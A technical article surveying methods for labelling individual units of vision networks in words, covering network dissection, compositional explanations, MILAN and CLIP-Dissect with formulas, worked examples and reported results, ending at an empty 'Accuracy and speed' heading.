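# Describing the Units of Vision Networks in Free Text with CLIP and Captioning Models

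## Network dissection and its fixed list of concepts

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and outputs a category, such as "kitchen" or "runway". It has layers of learned filters between input and output, often with hundreds of filters in a layer. Training determines what each filter responds to, and interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards what that is. One way is to label each filter in words. People can write these labels by looking at the images that activate a filter, but doing this for a whole network takes a great deal of work. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, automated the labelling. It compared the places where each filter is active with outlines that people had drawn around objects, parts and materials, and used the best-matching concept as the label.

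Network dissection can only return a concept from the list that came with its outlined images. Later methods removed this restriction by using models that connect images with language, so their labels can be phrases or whole sentences.

### One unit as an example

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene categories of the Places365 dataset. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, in which each filter passes over the whole picture and reacts to one learned pattern. Its last convolutional layer has 512 filters, and the output of each is a unit. More generally, a unit is any single part of a network that produces a value and gets a label. Many papers call it a neuron.

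For every photograph, unit 150 of that layer produces a 14×14 grid of numbers, its activation map. A high number in the top left cell means the unit responded strongly to the top left of the photograph. To learn what the unit responds to, researchers feed the network a collection of images, the probing set, and record the maps. Here the probing set was Places365 photographs held back from training. The images or image regions that activate a unit most strongly make up its exemplar set.

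Unit 150 responds to airplanes. None of the 365 categories is "airplane"; the nearest are scenes such as airfield, hangar and runway, which do not always contain an airplane. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

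### The 2017 procedure

Network dissection needs images on which someone has marked every concept. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one, Broden, and tested each unit against 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colors. Most concepts have segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the concept. Texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

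For each unit, the procedure first finds the activation value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, filling in the new positions by interpolation, and keeps the pixels above that value. The result is a mask of where the unit is strongly active. The score for a concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

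IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

M(x) is the unit's mask on image x, L(x) is the concept's mask, and the bars count pixels. Both sums run over the whole probing set, leaving out images with no annotation of the concept's category. Three tiny images are enough to work one through for the concept "airplane":

| Image | Unit's pixels | Airplane pixels | Shared | Covered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
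| Airplane, unit active on part of it | 6 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| No airplane, unit active anyway | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Airplane, unit silent | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | 9 | 15 | 4 | 20 |

The IoU is 4/20, or 0.20. False alarms and misses both enlarge the denominator. Network dissection labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

That cut-off looks lax, but scores are low partly because a unit's mask is small. The mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels, so if walls cover 5%, a unit that fires only on walls cannot score above 0.5/5, or 0.10. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the method because even the best example units in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only 30%, few units pass 4%, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The mask's small size can explain low scores for large concepts such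 as walls and sky, but not for small ones.

Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge the labels. Workers saw 15 images per unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. The comparison covered only units for which workers had agreed with a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet network, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the low first-layer figure for automatic labels to Broden, whose colors and textures fit only a minority of the units.

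### Masks from a model, and labels with logic

In the 2020 version, a segmentation model, which assigns concepts to pixels, supplies the masks, so the probing set can consist of photographs that nobody has outlined. The list grew to 1,825 concepts, partly because Bau and colleagues divided each object class into top, bottom, left and right halves. They also moved the threshold from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%. Under these settings, unit 150 matches "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. The reference masks are rough, since the segmentation model reaches a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects. Because that model had to learn from outlined images, the method still depends on dense annotation, and it still cannot name a concept outside the model's training, as Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect*.

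Another complaint in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* is that an overlap score doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for anything. Bau and colleagues had tested this separately in 2020 by forcing units to output zero. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on the category "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%.

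Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the list but let a label combine its entries with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the last convolutional layer of another scene classifier, a ResNet-18. Network dissection labels unit 106 of that layer "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and one of ten concepts raises it to 0.17. The longer formula includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, but excludes football fields. So the unit responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single entry on the list.

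Testing every formula is infeasible. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that it would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in Mu and Andreas's setting. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which repeatedly extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results. This can discard the best possible formula, but the mean IoU over the layer still rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things.

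Formulas can only combine concepts that are already on the list. For example, one unit detects vertical rails, but its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because Broden has no annotations for vertical rails.

### What the list leaves out

Network dissection needs pixel annotations for every concept. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe the annotation work as costly and prone to inconsistencies. Few datasets have such annotations, so researchers can test units only against the concepts in those datasets. The annotations also apply only to particular images, so anyone who wants to probe a network with a new kind of image must annotate the new images or find a segmentation model trained on similar annotations.

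If a unit responds to a concept that isn't on the list, network dissection gives it a wrong label or none. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that such a unit would score badly even if its concept was clear to a person. In one of their examples, people described a unit as "horizontal lines", but the method labeled it "crosswalk".

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, give a harder case from a scene classifier. The unit is active on patches of grass near animals, but not on other grass. Network dissection could label it "grass", but that would be wrong for lawns without animals. Those lawns would also lower the IoU, perhaps below 0.04, and then the unit would have no label. Combining concepts with AND does not help, because AND works pixel by pixel, and hardly any pixel is both grass and cow. "Near" is a relation between two places,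 and Mu and Andreas left relations to future work. Others have since added relative position to the formulas, according to La Rosa and Gilpin, but only between concepts that already have masks.

### CLIP and captioning models

CLIP measures how well a text fits an image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two encoders together, one for images and one for texts, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. In each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs (how closely their vectors point in the same direction) and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the exact words of each text, but found it far more efficient to predict only which text belongs to which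 image. After training, a user can type in any set of names and choose the one whose vector is most similar to the image's, without annotated examples of the concepts. But CLIP gives one vector for the whole picture, so the comparison does not show where the concept is. Models of this type are still in use. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, report that a recent one, SigLIP 2, chose the right name for 84% of the ImageNet photographs they tested.

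A captioning model writes text about an image. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) describes a model with an image encoder and a sentence generator. The generator produces a probability for each possible first word given the image, then for each possible second word given the image and the first word, and so on until it emits a stop marker. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, and training raises that product for captions that people have written. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu and colleagues, 2015) added attention, which lets the generator draw on a different part of the image for each word. MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues' labeling method, adapts this design. Captioning has since advanced so far that *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 6,000 pairwise comparisons by human judges, found that leading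 models such as GPT-4o equaled or surpassed people at long, detailed descriptions. Labeling a unit is a somewhat different task, because the text has to state what highlighted regions from several images have in common.

### A very long list is not free text

Neither tool needs outlines for each new concept, and researchers call the resulting methods "open vocabulary". *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) applies the term both to MILAN, which composes a phrase word by word, and to CLIP-Dissect, which only chooses from a list that the user supplies, usually the 20,000 most common English words.

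Extending such a list takes only some typing, which is an advantage over Broden. But a list of single words does not contain "grass near animals", and a vocabulary of 20,000 words gives eight trillion three-word sequences. Vinyals and colleagues made the same argument against ranking ready-made captions, since the number of possible sentences grows exponentially and a stored one will seldom fit a new image. A model that chooses from a list must also pick a name when the right one is missing. Reichard, Rizzoli and colleagues (2025), in *From Open-Vocabulary to Vocabulary-Free Semantic Segmentation*, give the example of a bathtub in the middle of a hotel room. If the user has not listed "bathtub", an open-vocabulary segmentation model may call it a bed or a table. They add that a longer list can make errors more likely, because the names become easier to confuse.

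Free-text descriptions avoid this problem but are harder to score. For example, unit 106 does not respond to football fields, so it is unclear whether "sports field" is a correct label or too vague. Kisel and colleagues faced a simple version of this difficulty in image classification, where they graded each free-text answer by matching it to the class name with the most similar text vector. Earlier researchers had matched strings instead and concluded that models did worse when answering in free text. With the better matching, half of the models did better in free text than when choosing from the full list of 1,000 names.

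Network dissection defined the correct label as the listed concept with the highest IoU. Kopf and colleagues observe that its successors each optimize their own criterion, and that there is no consensus on what makes a label good. These methods define a correct label in four ways. In MILAN, it is what people would write on seeing the images that activate the unit most strongly. In CLIP-Dissect, a label is correct if the images that fit it best, as measured by CLIP, are also the ones that activate the unit. Methods built on open-vocabulary segmentation still use overlap as the criterion, but replace the human outlines with regions that a model finds for any concept the user names. Under the fourth definition, a correct label predicts how the unit will respond to new images, so a language model can propose a label, test it and revise it.

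## Labels learned from human descriptions: MILAN

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) imitates the way people label units by hand. Hernandez and colleagues paid people to write tens of thousands of descriptions of exemplar sets, then trained a captioning model on them to describe the units of other networks. They count a label as correct if it is what a person would say the exemplar regions have in common and is also specific to the unit. Specificity matters because people often give true but broad answers. "Animals" may fit every region in an exemplar set and still be a poor label because it also fits the exemplar sets of many other units.

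### What people notice

The best reason to rely on people is that they notice things nobody thought to list. Hernandez and colleagues asked three people to describe one unit of a ResNet-152 classifier, and the three wrote "objects that are in pairs", "two of the same object next to each other" and "the edge of two round things next to each other". Segmentation datasets have masks for objects and their parts, but not for being one of a pair. Other people named a color ("bright red and yellow objects"), a position on a body ("upper portion of animal legs") or an arrangement of lines ("lines radiating out from a common nucleus").

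After training, MILAN can label units that no person has described, using phrases such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" and "splashes of water". Hernandez and colleagues point out that "splashes" has no clear equivalent in the concept lists used for network dissection or Mu and Andreas's formulas.

A phrase can also describe a mixture of concepts. MILAN's project page shows a ResNet unit that responds most strongly to birds and poles. Network dissection could assign only one of the two labels, and a formula could combine them only if the list of concepts contained both.

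MILAN has no cut-off like network dissection's IoU threshold of 0.04, so it describes every unit. This helps with units whose concept is missing from network dissection's list. But MILAN also describes units with no clear pattern, and readers can't tell from the wording that those descriptions are guesses. The descriptions also cover only a unit's strongest responses, and Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that these don't fully show what the unit does.

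### Sixty thousand descriptions

Existing caption datasets were no use for training, because each caption describes the scene in a single picture and may leave out the texture or edge that a unit responds to. Hernandez and colleagues therefore built their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, from the units of seven networks:

| Network | Task | Training images | Units described |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classification | ImageNet | 1,152 |
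| AlexNet | Classification | Places365 | 1,376 |
| ResNet-152 | Classification | ImageNet | 3,904 |
| ResNet-152 | Classification | Places365 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | ImageNet | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | Places365 | 4,992 |
| DINO | Learning image features without labels | ImageNet | 1,200 |

The first six are convolutional networks. DINO is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another through attention.

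For each of these roughly 20,000 units, Hernandez and colleagues selected the 15 images with the strongest activation. On each image they highlighted the region where the unit's activation exceeded its 99th percentile. Three crowd workers described each set of images, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. The workers had first passed a short test in which they chose the best description for two other units. They earned 8 cents per description and spent about 30 seconds on each.

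Workers had to summarize everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, and were told that the regions might show one thing or several. They described one unit at a time and did not have to say how it differed from others, so they had little reason to be specific. For example, Hernandez and colleagues report that people described one AlexNet unit as responding to text, although it responds specifically to text on screens.

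People can also summarize the same images quite differently. Three workers described the images for one ResNet-152 unit as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The first listed the contents, the second named a shape they might share, and the third mentioned a single kind of animal. If a correct label is what a person would say, this unit has several correct labels, and some are much better guides to the unit than others. Such differences are common in the data, and average agreement between workers is low.

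MILAN's descriptions vary with depth as expected, since early layers tend to respond to colors and simple patterns, and later ones to objects. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives fall from 24% of the words in first-layer descriptions to 10% in the fifth layer, while nouns rise from 38% to 46%.

### From masked images to words

MILAN estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would write a description d after seeing a unit's exemplar set E. It does this with a modified version of the captioning model from *Show, Attend and Tell*. The original model was designed to describe one whole image, so Hernandez and colleagues adapted it to describe parts of 15 images at once.

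The images first pass through a ResNet-101 classifier, which Hernandez and colleagues left unchanged. It only extracts visual features and is separate from the network whose units MILAN describes. MILAN reads the classifier's activations at five depths, from the first convolutional layer to the last group of layers. Early activations carry information about color and edges, and late ones about objects, so the captioning model can use both.

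At each depth, MILAN shrinks the mask to the size of the activation map, multiplies the two, and adds up the result for each channel. Activations outside the highlighted region don't contribute to these sums. MILAN then joins the sums from all five depths into one vector of 3,904 numbers per image.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) decoder then generates the description from the 15 vectors, one word at a time, keeping a memory of the words so far. Its attention mechanism weights the 15 images, so each word can draw on some images more than others. In the original captioning model, attention weighted places within one image. Each description is limited to 15 words and punctuation marks in total.

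A second LSTM estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use description d for a unit, regardless of which unit it is. It has two layers and learns only from the text of the 60,000 descriptions. "Animals" gets a fairly high p(d) because people wrote it often, while "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" gets a very low one.

### Rewarding specific descriptions

Captioning models are known to favor stock phrases, so the simplest way to choose a label, taking the description with the highest p(d|E), can select a sentence simply because all its words are common. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) tested this bias by pairing the five most common captions in a training set, such as "a man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court", with photographs that lacked at least one of the objects mentioned. For 73% of the photographs,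 the captioning model gave one of these wrong captions a higher probability than one of the captions people had written for that photograph.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how likely a description is for these exemplars with how likely it is in general:

pmi(d; E) = log [p(d, E) / (p(d) p(E))] = log p(d|E) − log p(d)

The second form follows because p(d, E) = p(d|E) p(E), so p(E) cancels. If a description is just as likely for units in general as for this unit, its PMI is zero, even if it fits this unit well.

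By Bayes' rule, PMI also equals log p(E|d) − log p(E). Since p(E) is the same for every candidate description, the description with the highest PMI makes the exemplars most probable. Of all the candidates, it would give someone who read only the description the best chance of guessing which regions it came from.

In practice, choosing by PMI alone produces clumsy language, because subtracting log p(d) penalizes common words such as "the". It also favors strange phrases. Suppose a garbled phrase has a probability of one in a million given the exemplars and one in a billion in general. It is a thousand times likelier for this unit than for others, so it has a high PMI, yet almost nobody would write it. Hernandez and colleagues therefore adopted a weighted form, following Wang and colleagues:

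wpmi(d) = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

The formula reduces to ordinary captioning when λ = 0 and to PMI when λ = 1. For values in between, it equals (1 − λ) log p(d|E) + λ pmi(d; E), a weighted average of the two. Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2 in all their experiments, which gives captioning four times the weight of PMI.

An invented example shows what this setting does. Suppose a unit responds to grass near animals and two descriptions are competing (the logarithms are natural):

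| | "animals" | "grass near animals" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the exemplars | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability for any unit | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Score at λ = 0 | −1.20 | −3.00 |
| Score at λ = 0.2 | −0.88 | −1.61 |
| Score at λ = 1 | 0.41 | 3.91 |

"Animals" is only 1.5 times as likely for this unit as for units in general, while "grass near animals" is 50 times as likely, so PMI scores the specific phrase much higher. At λ = 0.2, however, "animals" scores higher. "Grass near animals" is 200 times rarer in general, which at this λ makes up for being at most 2.9 times less likely given the exemplars, but it is six times less likely. The two scores are equal where log 0.30 − λ log 0.20 = log 0.05 − λ log 0.001, which gives λ = log 6 / log 200, or about 0.34.

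The search further limits the correction. MILAN can't score every possible sentence, so it runs a beam search on p(d|E) that keeps the 50 most probable descriptions, and ranks only those by weighted PMI. This excludes any specific phrase that ordinary captioning ranks below the top 50.

Even so, the correction brought the labels closer to what people wrote. Hernandez and colleagues measured this with BERTScore, which compares two texts through the word vectors of a language model. It matches each word to the most similar word in the other text, averages these similarities in both directions, and combines the two averages. For each of four classifiers, Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on the other networks in the dataset and compared its labels with the human descriptions:

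| Network left out of training | Captioning only | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN also scored higher than network dissection on all four. But these scores do not show that the labels are specific, since the human descriptions are often generic themselves. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found that the label "depictions", applied to every unit, matched the human descriptions of 103 ResNet-152 units better on average than MILAN's labels did.

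Bai and colleagues also tested labels on a task where vagueness is a handicap. They labeled the units in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and used the labels to find units that could recognize classes from other datasets. For each class, they picked the unit whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how often a random image of the class activated that unit more strongly than a random image of something else, where 50% is chance. Units picked using MILAN's labels scored 59% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on both CIFAR-100 and Places365. Units picked using labels from Bai and colleagues' own method, which has a language model summarize image captions, scored 70%, 74% and 71% on the same three datasets. Both methods labeled the same network, so MILAN's labels missed better units. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because MILAN's labels are very generic. If so, λ = 0.2 may be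 too weak a correction, though nobody in this exchange tested other values on the task.

### Networks unlike those in the training data

MILAN is only useful if it can describe units of networks for which nobody has collected descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by training it on one part of MILANNOTATIONS and comparing its labels for another part with the human ones:

| Units used for training | Units used for testing | BERTScore |
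|---|---|---|
| 90% of one network | Remaining 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| All convolutional networks | DINO | 0.34 |
| Networks trained on ImageNet | Networks trained on Places365 | 0.30 |
| Networks trained on Places365 | Networks trained on ImageNet | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

MILAN's descriptions of DINO's units score about as well as its descriptions of AlexNet's units do when it has learned from ResNet-152. This is encouraging because DINO is a vision transformer, which is built quite differently from the convolutional networks in the training data.

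MILAN's scores drop more when it learns from classifiers and describes BigGAN's units than the other way round, although Hernandez and colleagues describe the step from BigGAN to classifiers as the hardest because it has the lowest score, 0.27. BigGAN's units score 0.49 and 0.52 when MILAN has learned from the same network, and 0.34 when it has learned only from classifiers. Classifier units score between 0.28 and 0.47 when MILAN has learned from their own networks, so the drop to 0.27 is smaller for most of them.

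Two people describing the same unit agree only to about 0.17 to 0.27 on this measure, so scores near 0.3 are better than they look. Hernandez and colleagues treat these tests as a sanity check on the captioning model, not as direct evidence that the labels are useful.

MILAN makes several kinds of errors. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to an AlexNet unit that responds to brass instruments, among other things. Both are tangles of shiny yellow curves, so the mistake is understandable, but the label alone would mislead a user. For a BigGAN unit that a person described as "sea life", MILAN wrote "similar color patterns", which is too vague to be useful.

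A third error may come partly from how MILAN applies its masks. The highlighted regions for a DINO unit showed the crowd at sports events, but MILAN labeled the unit "athletes". MILAN masks the activations of the ResNet-101 rather than the photograph, and in late layers each activation depends on a large area of the image. Information about the players can therefore reach the captioning model from positions inside the crowd.

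MILAN also drops parts of mixtures, although naming them is one of its advantages. For a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it missed the cupcakes. For a unit that a person described as "fruit, insects, food", its label was only "food". Another label, "sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", repeats a phrase until the decoder reaches its length limit.

Across these tests, the labels average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for human descriptions. They use about 1,000 different words, while the human descriptions use 4,600. Adjectives make up 19.8% of the words in the labels and 9.4% in the human descriptions. The method probably explains some of the brevity, because every extra word lowers a description's probability and a λ of 0.2 offsets only part of this reduction.

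### Three uses of the labels

Hernandez and colleagues argue that a labeling tool should be judged by whether people can act on its labels, and they tried MILAN on three tasks.

**Which units matter.** "Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" uses MILAN to label the units of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then ranks the units by properties of their labels, such as the number of adjectives, nouns, verbs or prepositions. It sets units to zero in steps of 2%, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the network's accuracy after each step. Accuracy fell much faster when the removed units had many adjectives or prepositions in their labels than when they had many nouns or were chosen at random. This suggests that the network depends heavily on units for attributes and relations. But units with adjectives in their labels are most common in early layers, where damage affects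 all later layers, so the ranking does not separate the effect of what a unit responds to from the effect of its position in the network.

Another ranking ordered units by the largest difference in meaning between any two words in their labels, a rough sign that a unit is polysemantic. Removing the units ranked highest did less harm than removing random ones. Some of them also make the network easy to fool. One such unit had a label that mentioned both animals and vehicles, and it strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When Hernandez and colleagues pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as an amphibian. Mu and Andreas had constructed similar attacks from their formulas.

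Some researchers blur the faces in training images to protect people's privacy. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether this prevents networks from learning units selective for faces. They compared 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces to the same architectures trained on the ordinary version. They searched MILAN's labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected each matching unit by hand, using exemplar images with unblurred faces. The ordinary networks had 213 units selective for human faces. The networks trained on blurred faces had 142, a third fewer, and a few units in these networks responded preferentially to women's faces or to Asian faces.

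Here people used MILAN as a search tool and made the final decision themselves. Inspection could remove wrongly flagged units, but it could not recover face units whose labels contained none of the five words, so the true totals may be higher in both groups.

**Removing a false clue.** In the last task, Hernandez and colleagues deliberately trained a ResNet-18 to rely on text printed in its images. They used ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each, and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the images. In the test images, the printed name was random and usually wrong. The network reached 58.8% accuracy on these, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text.

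MILAN's labels for 300 of the network's 1,024 labeled units contained "text", "word" or "letter". Hernandez and colleagues removed each of the 300 on its own to see how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation images, which resembled the training data. They then deleted the units one after another, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading test images had risen by 4.9 percentage points, just under half of the gap. When they ranked all 1,024 units the same way, without using the labels, deleting units raised accuracy by less than one point, so the improvement came from knowing which units respond to text.

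Choosing to stop at 13 units required the misleading images, which someone who didn't know how the clue would fail in practice would not have. Using only the validation images, Hernandez and colleagues would have stopped after 8 units, with a gain of 3.1 points. This is the strongest of the three results because it compares the labels with a procedure that doesn't use them. But it is also a favorable case, because the experimenters had planted the clue and knew which words to search for.

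### Other models trained on the same data

Later researchers replaced parts of MILAN and kept its dataset. In *MAMI*, Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve performance on long descriptions, which run to as many as 47 words in this dataset. Their decoder computes attention in three ways and adds the results. They trained it on the Places365 part of MILANNOTATIONS and retrained MILAN on the same images for comparison. On the three networks combined, their model had a BERTScore of 0.481, compared with 0.473 for MILAN, and a BLEU score, which counts matching sequences of words, of 17.7, compared with 14.6.

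The combination did not always help on single networks. For AlexNet, BigGAN and ResNet-152, one of the other attention mechanisms used alone gave the best BERTScore. Some of the new labels are clearly fuller, though. For one unit, the retrained MILAN produced "roofs and roofs", while MAMI produced "pizza and roofs". The human description of that unit mentions a pizza along with the tops of buildings and furniture.

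In *DeViL*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) made a larger change by training a network to translate visual features into a prompt for an existing language model, which then writes the description. This lets the system write more fluent English than MILAN's small LSTM could learn from 60,000 short phrases. Yet the mean BERTScore over the same 13 generalization tests rose only from 0.362 to between 0.382 and 0.384, depending on the vision network. ClipCap, an ordinary captioning system retrained on the same data, reached 0.381.

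ClipCap and DeViL scored within 0.003 of each other and only about 0.02 above MILAN. Better language generation evidently adds little to the score, and disagreement among the people who wrote the descriptions probably limits how high any system can score. Kopf and colleagues note that MILAN's dependence on those descriptions also restricts where it can be used. A network for medical scans, for example, would probably need new descriptions written by people who know what the scans show.

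## Labels chosen by image-text similarity: CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect labels a unit with the phrase whose CLIP score rises and falls with the unit's activation. If a unit responds strongly to the photographs that CLIP matches with the word "airplane" and weakly to all others, its label is "airplane". The method does not need people to write descriptions or mark the airplanes in the photographs.

The main attraction of CLIP-Dissect is that it requires little of the user. Oikarinen and Weng separated the probing set from the concept set, which network dissection ties together through its masks. The user can probe with any images, take concepts from any list of words, and doesn't need to train anything.

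The method needs only one number per image from each unit, so it works on any architecture. Oikarinen and Weng tried it on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Many of the units with the clearest labels responded to places, such as kitchens and highways, although the network was trained only on object categories.

### From images to a label

The first step uses CLIP alone. CLIP encodes each probing image as a vector Iᵢ and each concept as a vector Tⱼ, and the inner product of the two measures how well concept j fits image i. These scores fill a matrix P with one row per image and one column per concept:

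P(i, j) = Iᵢ · Tⱼ

The network under study plays no part here, so one matrix serves for all its units.

The second step runs the same images through the network. For each image, CLIP-Dissect averages a convolutional unit's activation map into a single number. The averages for all images form the unit's activation vector q.

The third step compares q with every column of P and labels the unit with the concept whose column is most similar. Here is an invented example with three images and three concepts:

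| Image | "airplane" | "zebra" | "beach" | Unit's average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane on a runway | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| Zebra in grass | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Airplane over a beach | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 2.6 |

The "airplane" column follows the unit's activation, since both are high for the two airplane photographs and low for the zebra. The "beach" column is high for only one of the images that activate the unit.

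### Four similarity functions

The labels depend heavily on how the third step measures similarity. Oikarinen and Weng compared four functions.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the activation vector and the concept's column point in the same direction. In the example, it is 0.96 for "airplane", 0.85 for "beach" and 0.55 for "zebra". This is the most literal reading of "rises and falls with the activation", because it uses every image. But most of the tens of thousands of images in a real probing set hardly activate the unit, and Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity gives those images too much weight.

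Rank reorder compares orderings instead of values. It reassigns the unit's activations in the order of CLIP's scores, so the image that best fits the concept gets the highest activation, and then measures the distance between the result and the original vector. For "airplane", the two orders agree and the distance is zero. For "beach", the zebra photograph gets 2.6 instead of 0.2 and the runway gets 0.2 instead of 3.1, so the distance is large. Oikarinen and Weng applied this function to the 5% of images that activate the unit most.

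WPMI is the weighted pointwise mutual information that MILAN also uses, but here the probabilities come from CLIP. A softmax turns each row of P into probabilities that add up to 1 over the concept set:

p(t|x) = exp(a · P(x, t)) / Σₛ exp(a · P(x, s))

The constant a controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the best-fitting concepts. The probability p(t|B) that concept t fits an exemplar set B is the product of p(t|x) over the images x in B. Averaging this product over all units in the layer gives p(t), an estimate of how well the concept fits units in general. The score is log p(t|B) − λ log p(t). Oikarinen and Weng used 28 exemplars, with a = 2 and λ = 0.6.

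SoftWPMI gives each image a probability of belonging to a unit's exemplar set. WPMI instead uses a fixed cutoff, counting the 28th image fully and ignoring the 29th, although nobody knows how many images represent a unit's concept, and the number may differ between units.

### Deriving SoftWPMI

Let m be the probability that image x belongs to the unit's true exemplar set. If the image belongs, it contributes the factor p(t|x) to the product. If it doesn't, it should have no effect, so its factor is 1. The expected factor is therefore

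m · p(t|x) + (1 − m) · 1 = 1 + m (p(t|x) − 1)

When m is 1, this is the ordinary WPMI factor, and when m is 0 the image drops out. Assuming that the images' memberships are independent of one another, the expected product equals the product of the expected factors. Taking logarithms gives the score for unit k:

SoftWPMI(t, k) = Σₓ log[1 + mₖ(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

As before, p(t) is an average over the layer, but it now averages the expected products. The independence assumption is more convenient than realistic, because if one photograph of a zebra belongs to a unit's exemplar set, others probably do too.

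Oikarinen and Weng set m by rank. It falls linearly from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. They set a to 10 and λ to 1, which makes the score plain PMI. MILAN uses a λ of 0.2.

A second invented example, with only two exemplars, shows the calculation:

| | "zebra" | "stripes" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the image with m = 0.998 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
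| Probability for the image with m = 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected factor, m = 0.998 | 0.601 | 0.301 |
| Expected factor, m = 0.97 | 0.515 | 0.321 |
| Product | 0.309 | 0.097 |
| Average product over the layer | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Score at λ = 1 | 1.13 | 2.27 |

CLIP scores "zebra" higher than "stripes" for both images. But "zebra" is only about three times as probable for this unit as for the average unit in the layer, while "stripes" is nearly ten times as probable, so CLIP-Dissect labels the unit "stripes". The label therefore depends on the other units in the layer. If enough of them responded to stripes to raise the average probability of "stripes" above about 0.031, the same two images would produce the label "zebra".

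The memberships range from 0.97 to 0.998, so the exemplar set is only slightly soft, and images after the hundredth still have no effect on the score. The softening matters more for exemplars that don't fit the label. In WPMI, one exemplar with a probability near zero pulls the product toward zero and can rule out an otherwise good label. In SoftWPMI, an image with membership m contributes a factor of at least 1 − m. A complete mismatch on the hundredth image therefore lowers the score by at most 3.5, since log 0.03 is about −3.5, and a mismatch on the strongest image lowers it by at most 6.2.

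The first term of the SoftWPMI score uses only the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly, so SoftWPMI also doesn't require a label to follow the unit's activation across all images. If the probing set is ImageNet's validation set, a common choice, those 100 images are 0.2% of its 50,000 photographs.

### Accuracy and speed

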